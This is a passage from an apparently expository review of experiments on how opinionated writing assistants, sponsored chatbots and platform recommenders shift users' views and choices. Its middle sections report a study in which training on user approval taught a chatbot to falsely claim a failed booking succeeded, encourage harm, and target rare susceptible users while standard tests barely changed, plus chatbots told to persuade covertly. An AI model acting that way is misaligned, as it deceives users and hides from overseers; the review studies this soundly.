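The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations (*d* = 0.44). The suggestions moved Indian essays toward unaided American ones (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American essays toward unaided Indian ones (*d* = 0.12).

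A simple classifier identified the writer's country 90.6 per cent of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5 per cent when they wrote with them. For the leave emails, which contain no festivals or dishes that would reveal the country, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

Some of this convergence was inevitable because the same model supplied much of the text in both sets of essays, about 53 per cent in the Indian essays and 42 per cent in the American ones. The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the evidence is weaker than it appears, particularly for the direction of the convergence. Correction of Indian writers' English probably does not explain the result, since the suggestions reduced grammatical errors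 about equally in both countries.

There is little sign that the suggestions changed what people liked. Three of the 36 Indian writers with suggestions named sushi, and none of the 24 without did, but the share who chose Christmas was nearly the same in both groups (13.9 per cent with suggestions and 12.5 per cent without). The descriptions changed more noticeably. One essay about Diwali written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one written with them described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

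### Assistants with an opinion

Unlike the researchers in those two experiments, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tried to push writers toward a particular view (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

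At first, the instruction often failed. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model continued the writer's argument because that was the most likely text. The researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the model arguing for its assigned side. Their assistant therefore resembles commercial steering more than ordinary predictive text, though it promotes an opinion rather than a product.

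Independent judges labelled every sentence, and their labels showed that writers with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the position it favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unaided writers (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). Both effects are small, but they followed a task that took about six minutes.

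Convenience explains only part of the effect. People who finished their posts quickly shifted furthest toward the assistant's view in what they wrote, but those who spent four to six minutes also shifted. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed.

A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 participants across two experiments (both described in Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions favouring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote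 unaided. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggestions but saw them while working out what to write. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the whole unaided group is less reliable than the main result.

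The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's opinions didn't change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Nobody has yet shown how long the change lasts, which affects whether it counts as a preference shift.

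### When does a warning help?

In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither group's opinions shifted any less.

Williams-Ceci suggests that writing may change people's opinions because they adjust their views to match what they have just written, infer their views from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. A warning doesn't remove these causes if the person still writes the same text. She wonders whether the warning has to appear alongside the suggestions.

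In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a chatbot set up to change their beliefs. When the interface labeled the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, people's beliefs moved 3.3 points toward its goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points without the labels. Part of that difference may reflect people's reluctance to admit they were swayed by something that had just been labeled as manipulative.

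A disclosure's effect can't depend only on its timing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared three groups of about 500 people: one saw no label, one saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and one saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion, even though people saw the disclosure before the chat. A label that only identifies a chatbot as AI adds little, because 98 per cent of the group without a label already knew they were talking to AI.

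The difference may arise because a forewarned person in a conversation can discount what the other side writes, whereas someone using autocomplete has to partly discount their own essay. To test this, researchers would need to give the same disclosure, at the same moment, to people writing and people chatting about the same issue.

### Assistants that sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choices instead of opinions. The researchers had 2,012 frequent e-book readers pick a book to receive from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five leading models from different companies. A fifth of the books were randomly designated as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one 20 per cent of the time.

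| How the system promoted sponsored books | Users who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

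Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and the reported score is the average across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero. With the chatbot that persuaded openly, only 22.3 per cent noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but it did when the chatbot tried to persuade users. The five models were about equally persuasive. Telling them to hide the persuasion roughly halved detection but also halved the persuasion's effect, measured from the 20 per cent expected by chance, so a sponsor would have to give up some sales to stay hidden.

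The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the sample size, the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points, so they don't prove that labels don't work. But even with a 12-point reduction, people would still have chosen sponsored books far more often than expected by chance.

To test whether people had ended up with books they didn't want, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants then learned which books were sponsored and could choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had produced real conviction.

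This commercial steering may have done users little harm. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, and the chatbot may have moved people between books they would have liked about equally. Most people also preferred a dollar to the book, so they had little reason to resist. We can't tell from the experiment how well the same chatbot would sell an expensive product, or one that suited the buyer badly.

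### Advertising in current assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT at the start of 2026 (KESQ, *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads appear on its free and low-cost tiers, which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa examined in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries on its search pages, and in AI Mode, its conversational search (Southern, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, 2026). Salvi and colleagues note that companies had earlier called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

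So far the advertisements seem to be mostly separate from the answers. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), a marketing blog's count, found advertisements on 29 per cent of commercial queries in AI Mode and 26 per cent in ChatGPT, and found that 88 per cent of advertisers weren't mentioned in the answer beside their advertisement. If that is right, current practice is closer to the neutral placement in the book experiment, which had little effect, than to the chatbot instructed to persuade. But the 88 per cent figure doesn't rule out that payment influences answers. Testing that would require knowing how often answers mention the same companies when their advertisements aren't running.

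An advertisement in a model's input can influence its answer even if nobody asks for that. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 per cent, even though it was clearly labelled for the model as an advertisement. A provider can avoid the problem by keeping advertisements out of the model's input, and outsiders can check for the effect by asking the same question many times with and without the advertisement.

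### Assistants trained on approval

Even without a sponsor, a chatbot can learn to influence people if its developer trains it on users' approval. Developers can collect this feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons without paying for it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated such training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what users had liked and less of what they had disliked.

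In one scenario, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking system returns an error. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or be violent, and the chatbot learned to give it. This took only a few rounds of training.

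The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, just as users' susceptibility was built into the simulations in which recommenders learned to polarise people. When the researchers then reduced the share of such users to 2 per cent, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

A hypothetical example shows why a chatbot trained to win approval can learn to treat susceptible users differently even when they are rare. Suppose an encouraging reply wins approval from 90 per cent of susceptible users and 10 per cent of everyone else, while an honest reply wins it from 30 and 80 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, being honest with everyone gets 79.0 per cent approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets 80.2. The gain is small, but the training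 objective doesn't penalise treating the groups differently, and anyone looking at average behaviour would see almost no change. The trained models' scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) often hardly changed.

In earlier simulations of recommenders, manipulation increased reward only over a long time horizon. Here the chatbot trained on conversations of one or two replies, where manipulation could still be rewarded because a single reply can flatter or mislead someone and earn the reward immediately. Making such a system optimize only for immediate reward would therefore not remove the incentive to manipulate.

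Williams and colleagues' safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer people away from booking instead.

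The models' written reasoning sometimes contained a plan to manipulate the user, usually for the user's supposed good. This looks like intent, in the sense of planning how to raise an objective. The researchers don't conclude that the models had such intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its reply.

The simulation by Williams and colleagues had no real users, but they point to a study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) studied how people evaluate sycophantic assistants, with 200 participants discussing opinions and 198 revising emails with an assistant's feedback. Studies like this can test whether ordinary people reward the wrong replies, which Williams and colleagues had to assume, but they don't show what a model would learn from those rewards over many rounds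 of training.

### One recommendation, three possible pulls

Suppose an assistant recommends a famous brand of running shoe. The brand may be the most likely next word because it appears so often in the text the model learned from. The brand's maker may have paid for the recommendation. Or the user may have mentioned liking the brand, and the assistant may have learned that users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

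Unpaid recommendations can matter commercially too. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), which analysed a consumer panel's browsing and chatbot conversations, reports that assistants can move people toward brands they had not engaged with before. This evidence is observational, but it means that a rise in a brand's sales after an assistant recommends it is not a sign of sponsorship.

Sponsorship is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can change the sponsor and keep the conversation the same. Separating the effects of probability and approval is harder, because both can lead an assistant to agree with its user. GPT-3 followed writers who argued against its instructions, although nobody in that experiment rewarded it for agreement. In the political conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated, the model was already quite sycophantic before they trained it on approval.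 Comparing the same model before and after training on approval, with the same questions and users, is more informative than measuring agreement alone, because any increase then comes from the training.

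## Randomised experiments run inside platforms

Companies routinely use A/B tests to compare two versions of a recommender on randomly chosen groups of users. With enough users, the groups are alike in everything except the version they get, so a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the version. The participants are using the product for their own purposes, and a test can include millions of them, enough to detect very small effects.

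A typical test lasts days or weeks and measures how people respond to the current form of the new version. If a change affects users mainly because the system later retrains on their responses, the test may end too early to show that effect. Retraining can also distort the comparison while the test is running.

### When both versions learn from the same users

The two versions in an A/B test often train on shared data, so each learns from behaviour that the other caused. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

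Suppose a video service tests a new version that shows more untried videos. Many of them are poor, so users click less, but the system learns which ones are good. The old version gets clicks on 10 per cent of its recommendations. Showing more untried videos would by itself cut that to 9 per cent, but what the system learns would add 4 percentage points if every user had the new version, and 2 points if half of them did. Switching everyone to the new version would raise the click rate from 10 to 13 per cent. In a test on half the users, however, both versions use what the system learns, so both gain 2 points. The new version gets 11 per cent and the old one 12, so the company drops a change that would have increased clicks.

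In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, ordinary tests overstated how often users took up recommendations, by a factor of nearly ten in the worst cases. A company can reduce the bias by training each version only on its own users' data, but then each version has less data, which may hurt one more than the other. It can also assign whole countries to a version, because people tend to watch what others in their country watch, but this makes the estimates less precise.

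Brennan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also looked for the bias in a live test on a large recommender. The test boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with recent content was higher where viewing overlapped more with viewing in the boosted countries. Data leaking from one group to the other would produce this pattern. The researchers accept that a correlation between countries is not rigorous proof.

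### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues is unusual because the researchers followed users for eight weeks after the change had ended. It took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which they do not name. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as a friend might, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these videos to a random tenth of its users:

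1. When one of these users requested new videos between 1 and 5 a.m., the system scored the candidates as usual, taking into account the user's past behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
2. It added a fixed bonus to the score of each reminder video.
3. If the bonus lifted a reminder high enough, it entered the feed in place of another video.
4. Once a user had received one reminder, the bonus stopped for that user.

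The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who got no bonus. Reminders went to 18.5 per cent of the bonus group and 2.3 per cent of the comparison group, where the ordinary ranking occasionally selected one. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the bonus group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher.

Those averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. If the whole difference came from people who received one because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by 93 per cent of the average user's late-night use. About a third of all users never opened the app during those hours, which lowers that average, so the increase was a smaller percentage of what the affected people would have watched anyway.

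The effect shrank after the campaign but did not disappear. Weekly figures, which differ slightly from the daily ones above, show the increase over the comparison group:

| | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 week later | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | 3.6% | Not distinguishable from zero |

The evidence for a lasting effect is much stronger for late-night use than for total use. The estimate for late-night use was still nearly four times its standard error in the eighth week, while the estimates for total use were only about twice their standard errors in the first six weeks after the campaign.

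This is the clearest published case of an intervention having the opposite effect to its stated aim. Among people who had not used the app late at night in the previous week, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower with the bonus. That is the only sign that the reminders worked as intended, and the difference could easily be chance. The platform earns money from advertising, shopping and gifts to live-streamers, all of which depend on use, so the failure was probably profitable, though nothing in the study suggests that the platform expected it.

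### Did the recommender learn something?

Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them, it collected little evidence of its mistake. They also assume that a platform doesn't revise its recommendations for every small piece of evidence, since revisions have drawbacks. A system can therefore stay in what they call an inaction zone, where its estimate is wrong but it has too little evidence to justify a revision.

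Suppose celebrity videos make up 2 per cent of a user's feed when 10 per cent would suit them best, and the system changes the feed only if its estimate of the best share moves by more than 3 percentage points. Ordinary viewing is weak evidence, so the system gives its old estimate 80 per cent of the weight and the new data 20 per cent. The new estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent, a move of only 1.6 points, so the feed stays the same. A campaign that shows more celebrity videos provides better evidence. If the new data then get half the weight, the estimate rises by 4 points to 6 per cent. The system raises the share to match and keeps it there after the campaign ends.

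On this account, the reminders exposed an existing taste, and a feedback loop then sustained the effect. The main alternatives are that the videos were a novelty, that they persuaded people to enjoy the app more at night, or that they worked as advertisements for celebrity content. The researchers couldn't inspect the recommender, so they tested these explanations against patterns in the data.

Novelty is the easiest explanation to reject, because it should have raised use only while the reminders were appearing, and the effect lasted for weeks after the bonus ended. Persuasion is harder to reject because, although Luo and colleagues argue that its effect would fade with the message, the effect on late-night use did fade, by about three-quarters over eight weeks.

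Luo and colleagues also compared 38 categories of video. Recommendations increased most in the categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign, as might well happen if the system had updated its estimate of these users' interests. The fraction of recommended videos that users played rose in almost every category, and it did not rise significantly more in the related ones. An advertisement for celebrity content should have raised that fraction mainly for celebrity videos and similar ones. The researchers conclude that the system had become better at picking videos within each category.

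But the share of games in the feed rose far more than the share of celebrity videos. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games rose from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of recommendations, while celebrity videos rose from 2.03 to about 2.04 per cent. Only about a sixth of the group received a reminder because of the bonus, so the changes in those people's feeds were perhaps six times as large. If the system had detected that users liked celebrities, one would expect celebrity videos to gain the most.

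The mix of categories could also have changed because people used the platform at different times of day. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, and the category figures cover whole days. If the feed contains more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m., people who stay up later using it will see more of both, even if the system has learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at noon would help to rule this out.

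Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change. This counts against users having grown fonder of the platform in general. It also makes a simple habit of staying up late less likely, since some of the extra time would probably have gone to live streams. This is the best of the tests, but it cannot rule out a habit of scrolling through short videos in particular.

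Another test divided users by how many celebrity videos they had been getting. The estimated increase was largest for users in the middle, where the system supposedly had the most left to learn. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so this test adds little evidence.

Luo and colleagues also point out that the bonus changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user receives in a day, which they consider too little for advertising to have had such an effect. This also weakens their own explanation, because one extra video gives the system very little to learn from. They acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a general advertising effect.

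The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the reminders increased late-night use, but weaker evidence that the recommender's learning was the reason. Both groups use the same model, so a lasting difference between them must be either in the users or in the system's records of them. The platform could have found out which by making the system ignore the campaign week's records for a random half of the people who had the bonus, much as the test for feedback loops restores an old model for half the users.

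Anything the shared model learned from the campaign would also have affected the comparison group. As with symbiosis bias, this would make the measured difference smaller than the full effect, although the researchers think the leakage was limited because only a tenth of users had the bonus.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Netflix test of many permanent changes to its recommender, unlike the single temporary change in the sleep campaign. For 60 days between February and April 2025, some subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, while others received every improvement Netflix released. The test covered 8,559,252 subscribers. All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project, and two also had university posts.

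Subscribers with the improved system watched 0.37 per cent more hours and played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles. The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommendation, rather than a search or a half-finished series, rose by 0.5 per cent. These effects are small, but they come from two months of routine engineering. In an earlier model-based estimate, about ten years of algorithmic progress increased the number of days with any viewing by 4 per cent. The two months of work increased it by 0.21 per cent, about a twentieth as much.

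The improvements also changed what people watched. The researchers sorted titles by number of plays and called the top 5 per cent superstars, the bottom half the long tail, and the rest the middle tail. Recommendations and viewing moved from the superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail's share hardly changed. A standard index of concentration, the sum of each title's squared share, fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays.

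Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit when it can't predict what a user would like best. Better software extracts more information from the same data, so it does this less often. The software can already predict who will like the hits, and it has too little data on obscure titles to recommend them to the right users. Titles of middling popularity have enough viewers to provide useful data and enough potential viewers for better recommendations to make a difference.

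The results are consistent with the system learning users' tastes, but the model assumes that explanation. In the model, users' tastes are fixed and a recommendation only makes a title easier to choose. The test measured viewing and did not check whether preferences had changed. One group kept an old version of the system, but the researchers did not compare its predictions with later behaviour, which a test of conformity to prediction would require. They also grouped titles by popularity and not by what each title costs or earns Netflix, so the shift to the middle tail is not evidence for or against commercial steering.

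Viewers finished, or watched a substantial part of, 1.3 per cent more titles and gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of titles watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share of titles given a thumbs-up when Netflix asked for a rating. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings did not measurably change. The researchers suggest that the extra titles were ones people would otherwise have skipped, and were a little less appealing than their usual choices. After adjusting for this, they couldn't tell whether the average match had improved or worsened. The increase in viewing is therefore fairly clear evidence that the system got better at getting people to start titles, but poor evidence of how much they enjoyed them.

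### Personalised podcasts at Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment at Spotify that measured how varied each person's choices were and how concentrated choices were across all users. It covered 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, all of them had a shelf of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the home screen. Software chose the podcasts for one group using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group got the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

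Personalisation raised podcast plays by 28.9 per cent, from a low base of about 77 per thousand users to about 99. The gain came from more people trying a podcast, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Among listeners, the variety of categories each person played was 11.5 per cent lower with personalisation. Personalisation had drawn in extra listeners, so the two groups were not strictly comparable, but variety also fell in a separate estimate for people who would have listened either way. Differences between listeners grew by 6 per cent. Both changes can occur together if, for example, each person plays only a favourite category and those favourites differ.

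Total listening became less concentrated on the most popular shows, as viewing did at Netflix. But Spotify compared personal suggestions with a list of hits, which sends people to hits, while Netflix compared a good personalised system with a slightly better one. Neither experiment had a group with no recommendations. The Spotify pattern does not always hold. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations made total sales less diverse and did not narrow individuals' choices.

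Podcast plays that began outside the home screen also rose, by 10.5 per cent, and the researchers suggest that personalisation may have affected people's preferences. But Spotify hid the shelf as soon as someone had played or followed any podcast, so a person who wanted another episode had to find it elsewhere in the app, which is a simpler explanation for the rise.

The follow-up also gives little evidence of a lasting change in preferences. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some vanished. After Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, any remaining difference would have been hard to see. Spotify had calculated the suggestions before the test and did not update them during it, so listeners' responses could not change what the shelf offered. The contrast with the sleep reminders is consistent with retraining having sustained the reminders'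 effect, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

### Emotional posts on Facebook

The best-known platform experiment is much older and had a much smaller effect. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a one-week experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in January 2012. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. It hid a similar number of posts at random from comparison groups.

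People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts (*d* = 0.02). This effect is roughly a tenth the size of the shift in opinion that the biased writing assistants caused. Hiding negative posts reduced negative words by a similarly small amount. The researchers interpret this as emotions spreading between people, although the words someone posts are only an indirect sign of how they feel.

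The study caused an outcry. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* attributes this to the fact that participants had consented only to Facebook's terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethics review. The journal had considered the paper fit to publish, but its editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

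### What companies choose to publish

Companies can randomise parts of a recommender that outsiders cannot change, such as the bonus for one set of videos. They also decide which experiments to run, and they may have reasons to avoid an informative design. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* gives the example of a company that keeps its test groups small because it wants all its users to have the same experience.

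Netflix had tested each improvement individually before adding it to the system and kept those that did well, so the rise in engagement from the combined package is unsurprising. The move toward the middle tail is more informative, because Netflix had not designed any of the changes to target titles by popularity. A company that keeps whatever raises engagement may also keep changes that alter its users, as in the simulations of selection among versions. The Netflix results could not distinguish such changes from better matching.

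Aridor and colleagues say that Netflix runs tests of this kind periodically. Readers can see the one from early 2025 but can't tell whether the others had similar results. If a company ran twenty tests of a harmless change and published only the most striking result, that result could be due to chance even though the experiment was sound. Meta's 2020 election studies reduced this problem by involving academics from outside the company.

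Published papers also leave out some information. The Chinese platform did not tell Luo and colleagues the size of the bonus, and they had to withhold some basic statistics. Spotify kept confidential some listener numbers and which podcast categories were most common. These omissions prevent outsiders from checking some alternative explanations, though they do not make the reported effects wrong.

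Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. The sleep-reminder paper describes a public-spirited campaign that backfired, and Holtz and colleagues warn that recommendations built only to raise listening can narrow what people hear. The sleep-reminder paper did not name the platform, which may have made it easier to release. Academic researchers and journals also prefer surprising findings, and a reminder to sleep that had no effect might never have become a paper. These experiments are good evidence that such effects occur on real platforms, but not of how often they occur.

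## Independent experiments on social media feeds

Researchers outside a company can't change its ranking, but they can change what reaches the user. Some have paid people to use a different feed setting. Others have reordered posts inside the browser, built a copy of a site, or run automated accounts. They can publish whatever they find, though they usually work with smaller samples than the company could use and see less of the system. Much of this research concerns politics, and it often measures opinions as well as clicks.

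### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and the algorithmic "For You" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 participants in the final survey, 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

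About three-quarters of the participants had been using the default algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
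| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people use X more. It also moved their policy priorities 4.7 percentage points toward issues that Republicans rank highly, such as immigration and crime, and raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, opinion became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

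Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, because that comparison had three times as many people. The reported figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 on the same index, which excludes a move back of 0.12.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning hostility toward supporters of the other party. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation by asking people how warmly they feel toward each side on a scale from 0 to 100.

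### Whom users came to follow

Gauthier and colleagues compared the content of the two feeds to investigate why switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off didn't change them back. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts differed by only one percentage point. The algorithmic feed had a higher share of posts from political activists (27.3 per cent against 21.5) and a much lower share from news organisations (11.3 against 26.7).

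People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative accounts, particularly those of activists. Posts from a followed account keep appearing in the chronological feed until the user unfollows it. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had never switched. If this explanation is right, users who turn the algorithm off stop getting its recommendations but still see posts from the accounts they found through it.

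The table fits this account. Seven weeks with the algorithm brought former users of the chronological feed roughly level with people who had used the algorithm all along. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so some of this similarity may be coincidence.

The main weakness is that nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing different people, and those on the chronological feed had opted out of the default. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics left the results much the same, but it can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. A more direct test would take the people who had switched to the algorithm, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone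 again some months later.

The evidence about following is also weaker than the evidence about opinions. Only 556 of the former chronological users are in that comparison, because the rest did not share their account names or the researchers could not collect their data. The experiment also did not randomise whom users followed, so someone whose opinion of the Trump investigations had changed for another reason might have followed conservative activists as a result.

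People's opinions may instead have moved because they saw less news. However, when people switched the algorithm off, news posts returned and their opinions stayed where they were. The loss of news could explain the results only if its effect lasted after the news returned.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best evidence on feed algorithms and political opinion came from studies that academics conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political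 knowledge, affective polarisation and issue polarisation did not change significantly over three months.

Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, this drastically reduced how much political news they saw but again had no substantive effect on polarisation. A third experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources, and this had no substantive effect on polarisation either.

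These results could be consistent with the X experiment if the algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off. Meta's users were switching the algorithm off, and doing so had no detectable effect on opinions on X either. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which pages and groups people joined, a chronological feed would keep showing them posts from those sources. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving a platform removes those sources too, and that this seems to have political effects. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 appeared to reduce support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

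The results for affective polarisation on X and Facebook do not conflict, because it did not change on X even when people switched the algorithm on. For other opinions, the algorithm's effects may persist after people switch it off, but nobody has tested this on Facebook. Switching it off would also change nothing if Facebook's algorithm had never affected those opinions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need people who had used Facebook without the algorithm and could now switch it on. Such people are hard to find because the algorithm is the default.

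The Meta experiments also can't show how much social media has contributed to polarisation over the years. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of each change at less than 0.03 standard deviations after about six weeks, compared with a national increase in affective polarisation of 1.1 standard deviations. If feed ranking had caused a third of that increase at a steady rate over ten years, its effect over six weeks would have been about 0.004 standard deviations, far too small for these experiments to detect. The same analysis also points to other reasons to doubt that social media played a large part.

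An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves everyone else's as it was. If an algorithm rewards angry posts and people learn to write more of them, those posts reach users of the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds misses that part of the effect.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

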